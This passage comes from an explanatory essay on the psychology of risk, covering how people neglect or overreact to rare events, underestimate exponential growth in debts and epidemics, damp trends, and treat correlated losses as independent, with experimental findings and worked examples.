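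The gap was about 20 points when one of the options was certain. When both options were risky, it almost disappeared on one measure and shrank considerably on the other. With a certain option available, the gap also grew as the rare outcome became rarer. But the "rare" outcomes in these experiments are common by the standards of disasters. Hertwig and colleagues counted any outcome with a probability of 20 percent or less as rare. The formula for missed events gives good reason to expect that people would neglect a danger with a probability of one in 1,000 even more, but these experiments didn't test dangers that rare.

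People stop sampling so early partly because small samples make options look more different than they are. Wulff and colleagues found that the average outcomes people drew from the two options differed by about 40 percent, whereas the true averages of described options differed by about 19 percent. A person who has seen seven wins from one option and none from the other feels no need to keep sampling.

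### Seen, but given too little weight

A rare event can have too little influence on a choice for two reasons. In *sampling error*, the person has seen the event less often than its probability implies, or not at all. In *underweighting*, the person has seen it as often as its probability implies but gives it less weight than that probability warrants. More experience corrects sampling error but may not reduce underweighting.

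*The psychology and rationality of decisions from experience* (Hertwig, 2012) reviews attempts to separate them. In one experiment, raising the payments tenfold led people to draw 33 times, and the gap fell from 27 points to 13. But when people had to draw 100 times, the gap was 17 points. Another team removed sampling error by arranging 80 draws so that each outcome appeared exactly as often as its stated probability, and still found a gap of 15 points.

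Another method gives one participant a written summary of exactly what another has drawn. The first such experiment found almost no gap, which suggested that sampling error explained the whole effect. A later one found that people who drew and people who read the summaries made similar choices after 5 draws but different ones after 50. Hertwig's explanation is that very small samples can make the choice so easy that everyone gives the same answer. If someone never draws the 32, for example, her partner chooses between a certain 0 and a certain 3.

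Wulff and colleagues avoided these complications by selecting cases in which people happened to see outcomes at close to their true frequencies. A gap remained in five of the six problems that had enough data. Sampling error therefore explains much of the gap, but not all of it.

People don't seem to misremember the rare events. When researchers asked how often these had occurred, the answers were accurate or slightly too high. One possibility is that recent outcomes count for more. Hertwig describes a model in which a person updates her opinion of an option after every draw:

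new value = (1 − w) × old value + w × latest outcome, where w = (1/t)^φ

Here t is the number of draws so far and φ sets how much weight recent outcomes get. The result is an ordinary average if φ is 1 and gives later draws more weight if φ is less than 1.

Suppose someone draws ten times from the option with a 10 percent chance of losing 32 and sees the loss once, on the third draw. With φ at 1, the option's value is −3.2, so she prefers a certain loss of 3. With φ at 0.5, the seven harmless draws that followed bring the value up to −0.55, so she takes the gamble. If the loss had instead come on the tenth draw, the value would be −10.1. Since a rare event has usually not happened recently, someone with φ at 0.5 will mostly neglect it, but overreact just after it happens.

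The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Of 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues examined, ten found that recent outcomes counted for more, nine found no effect and two found the reverse. Part of the gap may also arise because people who read the odds tend to give small probabilities too much weight. Hertwig cites two attempts to measure the weights people give to probabilities they have experienced. One found the weights almost exactly right, and the other found that rare events got too little weight. So a gap that remains when people's samples match the true odds doesn't prove that experience leads them to underweight rare events.

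### Overestimating an event while betting against it

People can also overestimate the probability of a rare event yet choose as if it were less likely than it is. Barron and Eldad Yechiam showed this in 2009 with a game in which players repeatedly chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 15 percent chance of losing 20 points. Both options lose 3 points on average. Players mostly chose the risky one, even though they estimated the chance of the large loss at about 25 percent. At that probability, the risky option would lose 5 points on average, so they should have avoided it.

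*Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events* (Szollosi, Liang and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments based on this game with 412 people in Sydney. Each experiment had 120 rounds. After the first 40, players also estimated the chance of the large loss in the next round. The outcomes had no usable pattern, but most players behaved as if they did. Just after a large loss, they thought another was unlikely and took the risk. As harmless rounds accumulated, they began to expect a loss and switched more often to the safe option. Ori Plonsky, Kinneret Teodorescu and Erev had earlier found the same swings in people's choices and called the effect *wavy recency*.

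This belief in a pattern can make people choose as if they underweight a rare loss while they overestimate its probability. The risky option is better in any round where the chance of the large loss is below 3/20, or 15 percent. Suppose a player thinks the chance is 5 percent in seven rounds out of ten and 70 percent in the other three. She takes the risky option in the seven rounds and the safe one in the three, so she seems to underweight the large loss. But her average estimate is 24.5 percent, well above the true 15 percent. Each choice follows from her estimate for that round, but she mistakenly believes she can tell in which rounds the loss is more likely.

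The data fit this account fairly well. In the second and third experiments, 77 percent of players gave estimates that rose or fell with the time since the last large loss, and 83 percent made fewer risky choices when their estimates were higher. Although players overestimated the chance of a large loss during the game, at the end they remembered about 15 large losses when there had been 18. Participants who made no choices and were paid only for accurate estimates looked for patterns less, and their estimates came closest to 15 percent.

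These players expected a harmless spell after a loss, whereas the people who searched for fruit or bet on slot machines in other experiments expected one success to follow another. Both groups assumed that the past sequence helps to predict the next outcome, but their expectations were opposite, and researchers would need to explain when each applies.

### Why extreme events come to mind

People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a heuristic Tversky and Kahneman named *availability*. It works when people remember common things more easily because they come across them more often, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. For example, a driver may remember one terrible crash far more clearly than 2,000 safe journeys.

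Lieder and colleagues argue that this bias can be a good use of limited time. Someone who can think of only a few outcomes should not choose them purely by how often they occur, or she will nearly always miss the important ones. They show that the best way to choose is roughly to think of each outcome with a frequency proportional to

probability × distance of its value from the average

For the motorcyclist, the disaster has a probability of one in a million and lies about a billion units from the average. All the other outcomes together have a probability of nearly 1 and lie about 1,000 units from it. Multiplying probability by distance gives about 1,000 in both cases, so half of the outcomes she imagines should be disasters. She then needs to imagine only one ride, instead of nearly 700,000, to have an even chance of considering the disaster.

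She would badly misjudge the risk if she counted all these imagined rides equally. The method therefore gives each extreme outcome less weight in the final estimate, to offset how often she thinks of it. With only a few imagined outcomes, some exaggeration remains. Lieder and colleagues accept this bias because it makes the estimate vary much less, the same trade-off that favours simple rules over regression in small samples.

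They suggest that memory could do most of this automatically if the strength of the trace left by each experience matched how far it was from what the person is used to. In their example, a gambler has lost $1 on 1,345 occasions and won $1,000 once. If he is used to his average result, a loss of about 26 cents, each loss leaves a trace of 0.74 and the win leaves one of about 1,000. The traces of all the losses also add up to about 1,000, so he is as likely to think of the win as of a loss, and he may well keep playing.

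Other findings support the role of memory. People recall extreme outcomes more often than moderate ones that occurred equally often, and the stronger this tendency is, the more the extreme outcomes influence their choices. But this account explains only how people treat extreme events they already know about. Availability can lead people to give too much weight to a familiar catastrophe, but it can't alert them to one they have never experienced, heard of or imagined, because they have no memory of it.

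Rats also seem to treat extreme losses as a special case once they have experienced them. In an experiment with 20 rats, each animal made about 6,000 choices among four holes over 41 sessions. The holes gave sugar pellets or time-outs, during which the rat couldn't get any food. Two of the holes could give a jackpot of 80 pellets and two could give a four-minute time-out, each with a probability below 1 percent. The holes that never gave the four-minute time-out had longer ordinary ones, so a rat that chose them to avoid the rare loss regularly lost a little more time.

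Thirteen of the rats accepted this and almost never risked the four-minute time-out, but they only sometimes chose the holes with jackpots. Rats that had just suffered the long time-out were more careful over their next ten choices, whereas a jackpot had little effect. For 17 of the 20 rats, a model that gave extreme outcomes a separate weight explained the choices better than one that put every outcome into a running average.

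The design may have helped the rats. The researchers placed the option that offered jackpots without long time-outs at the hole each animal had preferred in training. The rats also had weeks of practice and survived every disaster. Their behaviour shows that animals can learn to give up small regular gains to avoid a rare loss, but most people get far fewer chances to learn about a flood or a reactor accident.

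### Flood insurance and the slopes of Vesuvius

A homeowner deciding about flood insurance faces much the same choice as the students in Haifa. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* describes it as a choice between a sure payment and the risk of a much larger loss, and reports that relatively few Americans in flood-prone areas buy the insurance voluntarily. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two thirds of American properties exposed to flooding are uninsured. Price and the hope of government aid could also explain why so few people buy insurance, so the timing of purchases is better evidence of how people learn.

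In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) compared flood insurance records with the dates of large regional floods across the United States. The number of policies jumped in the year after a flood, then declined steadily to its earlier level. *Plugging the flood insurance protection gap with behavioral economics*, published by Insurance Business, reports that the increase is no longer statistically significant after nine years.

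One flood should not change a well-informed person's estimate of the risk so much, or so briefly. Suppose a town that has had one flood in 100 years has another. Someone who counts every year equally would raise her estimate of the yearly risk from 1 percent to about 2 percent, then lower it very slowly. Gallagher found that flood insurance purchases better fit a model in which people update their estimates by Bayes's rule but forget past floods or never had full information about them.

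A simple model of forgetting gives each year 80 percent of the weight of the year after it. A person who estimates the yearly risk of a flood this way will put it close to zero after a long time without one. Her estimate jumps to 20 percent in the year of a flood, then falls to 6.6 percent after five years without another and 2.1 percent after ten. If the true risk is a constant 1 percent, she overestimates it for about fourteen years and then underestimates it until the next flood.

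Forgetting can be sensible if the risk itself changes, because old floods are then a poor guide to a river with new levees or a different climate. But homeowners don't have to rely on memory. In a summary of the research, Gallagher (2014) points out that they make less use of information from floods many years ago, even though detailed risk maps already include it. Their insurance purchases follow recent experience instead.

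Purchases also rose, by a third as much, in communities that hadn't flooded but shared a television market with one that had. Some homeowners there may reasonably have concluded that they had underestimated their risk, since neighbouring areas often share rivers and weather. But they had also seen pictures of flooded houses, which would make a flood easier to imagine. In an article on Gallagher's work, the American Economic Association (2016) says that media coverage seems to have an outsize effect on how people perceive rare calamities.

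People buy more insurance after a flood, whereas players in the Sydney game thought a second loss unlikely just after the first. The players had 18 small losses in 120 rounds, so they could look for a pattern. A homeowner may see one flood in her life, and it may destroy her house. Olschewski et al. (2023), in *The future of decisions from experience*, note that most laboratory studies use a simplified task with two options and numerical feedback, which makes it risky to assume that people will respond to a real disaster the same way.

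People also resettle places that disasters once emptied. Hertwig gives the example of Mount Vesuvius, which buried Pompeii in AD 79. An even larger eruption in the Bronze Age covered land up to 25 kilometres away, and people abandoned the region for centuries. At least three million people now live in the area it destroyed, and the authorities have struggled to persuade them to leave, even with considerable financial incentives.

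If an eruption on that scale happened once in 4,000 years on average, someone who lived there for 50 years would have about a 99 percent chance of never seeing one. Hertwig explains why residents stay by distinguishing between learning about a risk from description and from experience, which is plausibly part of the answer. But residents also have jobs, families and homes there, and some may know the odds and accept them. Their decision to stay shows that a description as vivid as Pompeii need not outweigh a lifetime without such an eruption, but it doesn't show how much of that decision comes from misjudging the risk.

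### When people neglect a risk and when they overreact

People are most likely to neglect a rare event when they judge by their own experience and have had far fewer than 1/p occasions to encounter it, where p is its probability on each occasion. Neglect becomes more likely if the event last happened long ago or if nothing about it comes easily to mind. Alarm is most likely just after the event, among people who happened to encounter it early, and among people who have only read that it could happen. The same person can move from neglect to alarm and back even if the risk stays the same.

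News coverage can make rare events seem common. Suppose a country has 1,000 towns, each with a 1 percent chance of a flood in any year. Most residents could live in one of them for decades without seeing a flood, but they would see about ten a year on television. This much larger sample would give them an excellent estimate if they also counted the 990 towns that stayed dry, but those towns don't make the news. A viewer who remembers the ten floods and forgets to divide by 1,000 will think that floods are common, while one who relies only on experience of her own town will probably think that they never happen.

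## Extrapolating fast growth

Someone with complete and accurate records can still misjudge a danger that grows. If a city has 1,000 cases of an infection and the number doubles every three days, the city will have 32,000 cases after 15 days. A health official who expects another 1,000 cases every three days will prepare for 6,000.

Her mistake is an example of *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to judge compounding growth as if it were closer to linear. A related habit is *trend damping*, forecasting a flatter continuation than the trend in the data. Most of the growth that people meet eventually slows down, so a forecast that allows for this is often better, although both habits look like plain errors in the official's case.

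### Measuring the bias

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, describe the bias as a tendency to straighten out exponential curves when judging them by intuition. Their formula, as Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, present it, is

perceived amount = κ × (1 + ρ)^(βt)

Here κ is the starting amount, ρ is the growth rate per period and t is the number of periods. A person who judges growth correctly has a β of 1, and the further β falls below 1, the more she underestimates compounding. The city's infections double every three days, so ρ is 1 if a period is three days. The official's forecast of 6,000 then corresponds to a β of about 0.52, because 1,000 × 2^(0.52 × 5) is roughly 6,000.

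A fixed β is a somewhat different mistake from adding 1,000 every three days. After 30 days, the true number would be 1,024,000. Someone who kept adding 1,000 would expect 11,000, and someone with a β of 0.52 would expect about 37,000.

Levy and Tasoff (2012), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, also object to the formula because it implies that people get even the first period wrong, before anything has compounded. It also implies that people overestimate what is left of something that shrinks at a constant rate, but Levy and Tasoff found that they underestimate it. For example, an asset that loses 10 percent a year keeps about 59 percent of its value after five years, but a person who subtracts 10 percentage points each year expects 50 percent.

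They propose a different formula:

perceived amount = κ × [(1 + αρ)^t + (1 − α)ρt]

In this model, a saver thinks only a share α of her interest earns further interest. If α is 1, she predicts the growth of her savings correctly, and if α is 0, she expects them to grow in a straight line. Her prediction for the first period is correct whatever the value of α, because no interest has yet earned further interest.

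Levy and Tasoff estimated α for a representative sample of Americans, who answered financial questions online for money and could use calculators or ask friends. About a third had an α of 0, the median was 0.53, and 96 percent were below 1. Someone with the median α who judged infections the way she judges savings would expect about 10,700 cases in the city after 15 days. Neither age, education nor a graph of $100 growing at the relevant interest rate made a difference. In a separate laboratory experiment, participants' errors cost them $13.94 on average, but they would pay only $5.76 for the right answer, so most of them didn't realise how much help they needed.

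### The experiments of the 1970s

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on the bias. Researchers usually cite its finding, as given by Teichman and Zamir (2022), that 90 percent of participants gave estimates below half the correct answer and two thirds below a tenth of it.

In a 1977 follow-up, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar illustrate the difficulty with an index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 from 1971 to 1975. If the growth continues, the index reaches 22,026 in 1980. In the 1975 experiment, most people who saw such numbers behaved as if the exponent were about a fifth of its true size. That would put the index at only about 400 in 1980, less than if it kept rising by 93 a year, as it had from 1974 to 1975. People who saw graphs underestimated the growth even more, with a β of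 about 0.04.

Timmers and Wagenaar then inverted the numbers. Rising prices can be shown as the litres of petrol a dollar buys, and population growth as the land available per person. The same index then runs 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, and the correct prediction for 1980 is 3. This is much easier to believe, because the first five numbers already cover most of the fall. Students in Utrecht who predicted falling series had a median β between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of them gave roughly the correct answers. In a second experiment, 27 students judged which of two curves would reach the edge of a graph sooner. The curves always reached it together, but in 67 percent of the judgements the students chose the one whose steep part they had already seen.

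These figures from the 1970s are mainly of historical interest, because they aren't a reliable guide to the precise size of the bias. *On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022), a note in PNAS, finds that a seminal study of how laypeople extrapolate exponential growth is "seriously flawed", though researchers increasingly cite it. Hamann adds that the case shows how easily even experienced researchers underestimate exponential dynamics. The evidence that the bias exists doesn't depend on the early work, since Levy and Tasoff, and several teams during the COVID-19 pandemic, found it with new questions and participants.

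### Why growth usually slows

Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, give the ecological explanation. Growth speeds up at first because there is plenty of whatever it feeds on. Later it demands more than the surroundings can supply, so it slows and levels off. The two patterns differ by one term:

exponential growth: dN/dt = rN

logistic growth: dN/dt = rN × (1 − N/K)

N is the current number, dN/dt is how fast it is changing, and r is the growth rate. K is the *carrying capacity*, the largest number the environment can support. When N is much smaller than K, the term in brackets is close to 1, so the two equations give almost the same growth. When N reaches half of K, growth per head has fallen by half, and when N equals K, growth stops.

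The solution of the logistic equation, starting from N₀, is

N(t) = K / [1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀) × e^(−rt)]

Suppose the infection spreads in a city of 100,000 people, all of whom would eventually catch it. The table compares a forecast that adds 1,000 cases every three days with the two kinds of growth. The value of r is set so that cases would double every three days if nothing slowed them.

| Day | Adding 1,000 every three days | Exponential | Logistic, K = 100,000 |
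|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,980 |
| 9 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 7,480 |
| 15 | 6,000 | 32,000 | 24,400 |
| 21 | 8,000 | 128,000 | 56,400 |
| 30 | 11,000 | 1,024,000 | 91,200 |

Growth curves with this S shape are common. Harvey and Reimers cite studies that found them in populations of animals and plants, tumours, energy use, the spread of new technologies and of new forms of words, and donations after natural disasters. There are exceptions, such as predator and prey populations, which rise and fall in cycles, but steep rises don't last in those cases either.

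People familiar with such curves have good reason to expect a steep trend to flatten, even if the data show no sign of it yet. Tests on real data support this expectation. In 1985 Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie used the 1,001 series from the first large forecasting competition to compare two versions of a standard statistical method. One continued the latest trend in a straight line, and the other damped it, so that the forecast gradually flattened. The damped version was more accurate at longer horizons, and a later competition with 3,003 series gave the same result.

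A common way to damp a trend is to multiply the increase by a constant below 1 at each step. Suppose a shop sells 500 items a month and sales are rising by 10 a month. With a constant of 0.9, the forecast rises by 9 next month, 8.1 the month after, and so on. Damping matters mostly at long horizons. For next month, the damped forecast is 509 and the straight-line forecast is 510, but for two years ahead they are 583 and 740.

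Gardner and McKenzie also concluded that forecasters should damp more when a series is noisy or its trend erratic, because such data are a weaker guide to where the trend is going. People who forecast by eye do this too. But forecasting competition results, like take-the-best's average score, don't account for how much harm a mistake in any one series would do.

### Do people expect curves to flatten?

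Damping is often sensible, but that doesn't explain why people do it. Harvey and Reimers compare three explanations. The first is *under-adjustment*, in which a forecaster starts from the last point on the graph and moves in the direction of the trend, but not far enough. The second is that laboratory experiments produce damping by showing people many different trends, which leads them to pull each forecast towards the average. The third, ecological explanation is that people pull their forecasts towards the kind of growth they know from life.

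Under-adjustment implies that forecasts of a rising line will never be above its trend, however shallow the line. Suppose a line rises by 0.6 units per period and has reached 350. Eight periods later it should stand at 354.8, so a forecaster who starts at 350 and adjusts too little will predict a value between 350 and 354.8. Her error will be smaller on a shallower line.

Someone who instead mixes the trend she sees with a typical trend will underestimate steep rises and overestimate shallow ones. If she expects a typical rise of 2.2 per period and gives it a weight of one fifth, she will forecast a rise of 3.5 when the trend is 3.8, which is damping, and a rise of 0.9 when the trend is 0.6. Harvey and Reimers call the overestimate *anti-damping*, and they looked for it in three online experiments.

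In each experiment, participants saw a graph of 50 past sales or profit figures (losses, for some people in the last experiment) and clicked on it to forecast the next eight. In the first experiment, some curves accelerated, some levelled off and one was straight. The analysis covered 662 people, who each made 20 sets of forecasts. They mostly forecast too little growth on the steep curves and too much on the flattest ones, and both errors grew when the points were more scattered. People also gave lower forecasts for the same curve when most of the others in the set were flat.

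The next experiment used straight lines and paid British participants for accuracy, in case the first group had been careless. The 243 people in the analysis overestimated the shallowest slopes and underestimated the steepest, much as before. The overestimates are evidence against simple under-adjustment. They could be explained by saying that people sometimes adjust too much, but then the theory would no longer predict which error people make.

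These results could still have come from showing each participant a mixture of graphs, so in the last experiment each participant saw only one. Forecasts from the 965 people analysed were again too flat for straight and accelerating trends and slightly too steep for trends that were levelling off, so people must have brought some expectation about growth with them. They also forecast higher figures when the graph showed profits than when it showed losses, perhaps because they were optimistic or assumed that a company would act to reduce its losses.

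The results fit the ecological explanation, but they don't prove that people's expectation matches the world. Harvey and Reimers acknowledge that it is hard to predict how much people should damp without knowing the typical growth rate in their environment. The steepness of a line on a screen also depends on the scale of the axes. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) partly conflicts with these results, since the 521 people tested extended straight trends precisely and with little bias. Different slopes may explain the discrepancy, because Harvey and Reimers' participants were also fairly accurate on lines of moderate steepness.

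A 1983 study by Gideon Keren suggests that people learn what growth to expect from living through it as well as from seeing it on graphs. Keren showed Canadians and Israelis a table of food prices that had risen exponentially for four years, and asked them to forecast further rises. Both groups' forecasts were too low, but those of the Israelis, who had lived through much higher inflation, were considerably closer. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but if experience explains the gap, it won't help people forecast the growth of a new kind of danger.

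### Acting before the curve bends

An epidemic eventually levels off, as the ecological explanation predicts, but partly because it runs out of people to infect. King, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, explain this with R₀, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. In simple models, an epidemic starts to shrink once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune. With an R₀ of 2, that is half the population, and without a vaccine they have to catch the disease to become immune.

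Suppose the hospitals in the city of 100,000 can't cope once 10,000 people have been infected. In the logistic column of the table, total infections pass 10,000 soon after day 10, but daily infections keep rising until day 20. An official who waits for the curve to bend will therefore wait until half the city has been infected. If she relies on the straight-line forecast instead, she will expect the hospitals to cope until day 27.

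King and colleagues show how little warning exponential growth gives. In their example, someone puts one drop of water into an empty Olympic swimming pool and doubles the number of drops every ten seconds. The pool overflows after six minutes. After five minutes it is about 1.5 percent full, and ten seconds before it overflows it is only about half full. As they point out, exponential growth doesn't have to be fast, and a slow start is no evidence against it.

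Delay also multiplies the number of cases, rather than adding a fixed number as a linear forecast suggests. If cases rose by 1,000 every three days, each three-day delay would add 1,000 cases, but when cases double every three days, the same delay doubles the outbreak, whatever its size. In *Mechanics of pandemics*, Contreras, Dönges and colleagues (2026) express the delay in generations, a generation being the time from one infection to those it causes. If each case infects R others, a measure that comes k generations late has to control an outbreak about R^k times larger. With an R of 2.5 and a delay of three generations, the outbreak is about 16 times larger. The measure must also push R below 1, or cases will go on growing, only more slowly.

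So the official has to act while cases are few and strong measures look excessive, which King and colleagues note is politically difficult. The habit of damping also misleads people most at this stage, because the current number is small and they expect from experience that the rise won't last.

Nothing in a loan contract slows or caps the growth of unpaid debt. A loan of $1,000 at 20 percent interest grows to about $6,200 in ten years if the borrower pays nothing, but someone who assumes that interest adds $200 every year expects to owe $3,000. Stango and Zinman found that households with more exponential growth bias borrow more and save less, even after allowing for many other differences. Levy and Tasoff found that people who perceived compound growth accurately had 62 percent more savings than otherwise similar people who perceived it as linear. These are correlations, and being interested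 in personal finance could partly explain both the accuracy and the savings.

### Guesses from March 2020

For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) questioned Americans online in the second half of March 2020, when American cases were doubling about every three days. Participants guessed the total number of cases on each of the previous five days and, on average, underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7 percent.

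Respondents overestimated the number of cases for the first three days and underestimated it only for the last two, so their guesses rose in something close to a straight line while the actual count curved upward. Conservatives did this more than liberals. Lammers and colleagues link the difference to President Trump's remarks about how low the numbers were, though a survey like this can't show that the remarks caused it.

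Two experiments then tested ways to correct the mistake. In one, some participants read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly imagine a constant increase and that cases were doubling every three days. This made their guesses about the past week more accurate.

In the other experiment, participants estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead from the current number and the doubling time. Half answered at once, and the others first estimated the number after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days. The second group's final estimates were 173 percent higher, or about 2.7 times as high, although the steps gave them no new facts. Going step by step turns a difficult question into five easy ones, since most people can double 1,000 and then double the result.

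In both experiments, the participants who had help were also more in favour of social distancing. The evidence for this is modest. If the help had made no difference, chance would produce gaps at least this large about 2 percent of the time (p = 0.019 and p = 0.024). Lammers and colleagues don't say how much support rose, and they measured opinions, not whether anyone stayed at home. Earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed. These experiments took place while the virus filled the news, which Lammers and colleagues think may have made people readier to learn.

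Knowing that people tend to underestimate fast growth isn't enough to prevent the mistake. Schonger and Sele tested 227 people, nearly all of them students at Swiss universities, and asked them how most of the others would answer. More than 80 percent expected the others to guess too low, but most of them then guessed too low themselves when growth was fast.

Their main experiment compared two ways of giving the same information. Participants read that a country had 974 cases and estimated by intuition how many it would have 30 days later. One group read the daily growth rate and the other read the doubling time. Both groups also estimated how many cases the country would avoid by slowing growth from the faster of two rates to the slower.

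| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, growth rate | Median answer, doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases at 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases at 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

Doubling times helped a great deal. With fast growth, 90 percent of the students who read growth rates answered too low, against 67 percent of those who read doubling times. Their median answer of 256,000 matches eight doublings instead of the correct ten, so many of them may have lost count or stopped early. With slow growth, the median was slightly too high. Thirty days contain 3.75 eight-day doublings, and rounding up to four gives about 15,600.

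Schonger and Sele recommend converting growth rates into doubling times with the *rule of 72*, which divides 72 by the growth rate in percent. For cases growing 9 percent a day, the rule gives a doubling time of about 8 days, and for 26 percent, about 2.8 days.

The students did worst when estimating the benefit of slowing growth. This question matters most for policy, because governments usually choose between faster and slower growth rather than between growth and none. In the growth-rate group, 94 percent underestimated the benefit, as did 87 percent of the doubling-time group. Many gave an answer lower than the difference between their own two forecasts. Students who had made those forecasts first came closer to the difference, which suggests that officials should publish both totals so that people can subtract one from the other.

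The benefit of slowing the spread can also be expressed as time gained, which readers can calculate by simple subtraction. If cases double every three days, 974 cases become a million in about 30 days. If they double every eight days, this takes about 80 days, so the measures gain about 50 days. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* compares questions about time gained with questions about cases avoided, and reports that the bias appeared in the questions about cases.

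### Logarithmic scales

On a graph with a *logarithmic scale*, each equal step up the side multiplies the number of cases by the same factor, as in 10, 100 and 1,000, instead of adding the same amount, as in 200, 400 and 600. Exponential growth then becomes a straight line, which people are good at extending.

Experiments disagree about whether logarithmic scales help. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, about 120 participants each made forecasts from 20 graphs during the pandemic. Their forecasts were close to correct on logarithmic scales but much too low on ordinary ones. The underestimates were worst when the epidemic was already advanced. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, cite other studies with the opposite result. In one, the logarithmic scale made it harder to describe a graph and to make predictions from it.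 In another, even professional ecologists read graphs more accurately with ordinary scales.

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues thought the answer might depend on the task. They showed 95 students in Vilnius graphs of invented case numbers for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic, on either an ordinary or a logarithmic scale. The ordinary scale was much easier to read. For instance, 86 percent of students using it could say how many new cases Spain had on a given day, compared with 42 percent using the logarithmic scale. On the logarithmic graph, the point lay halfway between 100 and 1,000, which means about 300, but many students answered 500.

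Czech cases were following the same path as Spain's, only later, but on the ordinary scale they still looked more like Finland's small outbreak. On that scale, 60 percent of students correctly predicted that the Czech Republic would follow Spain's path, compared with 96 percent on the logarithmic scale. But when students had to estimate the number of cases on day 10, they guessed too low on the ordinary scale and too high on the logarithmic one. Computer science students did no better than language students at first, though they gained more from a short lesson on how the scales work.

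The difference between reading a graph and predicting from it explains much of the conflict, but it doesn't explain the study in which the logarithmic scale made prediction harder too. In a public notice, stating the doubling time is probably safer than showing a logarithmic graph, because readers don't need to learn a scale first.

### When the exponential forecast is the mistake

A forecaster who has learned to distrust straight lines can make the opposite mistake and extend an exponential curve past the point where growth must slow. In the city of 100,000, doubling every three days gives 1,024,000 cases by day 30, about ten times the population. The logistic model gives 91,200, so the exponential forecast is about 11 times too high, while the straight-line forecast is about 8 times too low.

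The exponential forecast is proportionally closer than the straight line for most of the month. On day 15 it is about 30 percent too high, while the straight line gives only a quarter of the true figure. The straight line becomes more accurate only around day 28, when more than four fifths of the city have caught the infection.

In a smaller population, such as an island of 8,000 people, the same infection would reach about 6,600 by day 15. Adding 1,000 every three days gives a good forecast of 6,000, while the exponential forecast of 32,000 is four times the island's population. Which rule works better depends on how far the growth still has to go.

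The early data often can't settle this. By day 9, the city of 100,000 would have about 7,500 cases and a city of ten million about 8,000, a gap that a few late test results could hide. By day 30, the larger city would have about 929,000 cases, ten times as many as the smaller one. Small errors in the growth rate matter too. If cases actually double every 3.5 days instead of the estimated 3, pure exponential growth leads to about 380,000 cases after 30 days instead of 1,024,000. King and colleagues warn that early estimates can also be systematically too high, because some people infect far more others than average. If a few of them happen to start the outbreak, it grows faster at first than it will later.

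A forecaster therefore has to use more than the curve to work out what will run out, and when. An infection can run out of people who can still catch it, or of contacts between them once they begin to stay at home. Schonger and Sele make a similar point about most kinds of exponential growth and suggest logistic models for the long run.

How much the choice of curve matters depends on the decision. The official needs to know the limit to predict how many people will have been infected by the end of the month. She hardly needs it to predict when the hospitals will fill up, because exponential growth passes 10,000 cases on day 10 and logistic growth passes that number less than half a day later.

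## Risks that strike everyone together

Suppose 10,000 households each have a 1 percent chance of losing everything in a given year. An average of 100 households will lose everything each year, whether the losses are independent or come from one common disaster. If the losses are independent, the number stays between 90 and 110 in about seven years out of ten, but with a common disaster, no households lose everything in 99 years out of 100 and all 10,000 do in the remaining year.

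A household can't tell from its own history whether a risk strikes households independently or all together, because either way it has about a 60 percent chance of getting through 50 years unharmed. Watching the neighbours can even mislead it. If losses are independent, a household that follows 100 others for five years will almost certainly see at least one ruined. If the danger is common to all, it has a 95 percent chance of seeing no losses and may conclude that there is hardly any danger.

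The difference matters when people try to protect one another. Suppose each ruined household loses €200,000, and the households set up a fund to compensate those that are ruined. If each household pays in €2,600 a year, the fund collects €26 million, enough to compensate 130 households. When losses are independent, that is sufficient in more than 99 years out of 100. If a common disaster ruins every household, losses total €2 billion, and the fund can only give each household back the €2,600 it paid that year.

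Even a slight connection between losses weakens the protection. If n households each have a probability p of ruin, and the correlation between any two households' losses is ρ, the standard deviation of the number ruined is

√(n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

For the 10,000 households, the standard deviation is 10 if ρ is zero and 100 if ρ is only 0.01. Adding more households to the fund doesn't solve the problem. With a million households, the standard deviation falls to 1 percent of the average loss if losses are independent, but stays about equal to the average loss if ρ is 0.01.

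People tend to treat losses as independent because most of the losses they see nearly are. One family's kitchen fire doesn't start another across town. People also expect disturbances to fade as they spread, and they often copy others because others usually know something. These habits work well in ordinary life, but each can hide a danger that many people share.

### Counting one source several times

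*Correlation neglect* is treating related pieces of information, or related losses, as if they were independent. A traveller who gets the same directions from three strangers has good reason to trust the directions, unless all three strangers looked at the same wrong map.

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2013) tested whether people notice when estimates share a source. They asked 140 people in Bonn, mostly students, to guess how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers produced equally reliable estimates with independent errors. In one round the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75.

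One group saw these four numbers. The other group also saw the first computer's 12, but go-betweens averaged each of the other estimates with that 12 and passed on the result, so this group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. The participants knew about the averaging and could undo it, for instance by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 to get 9.

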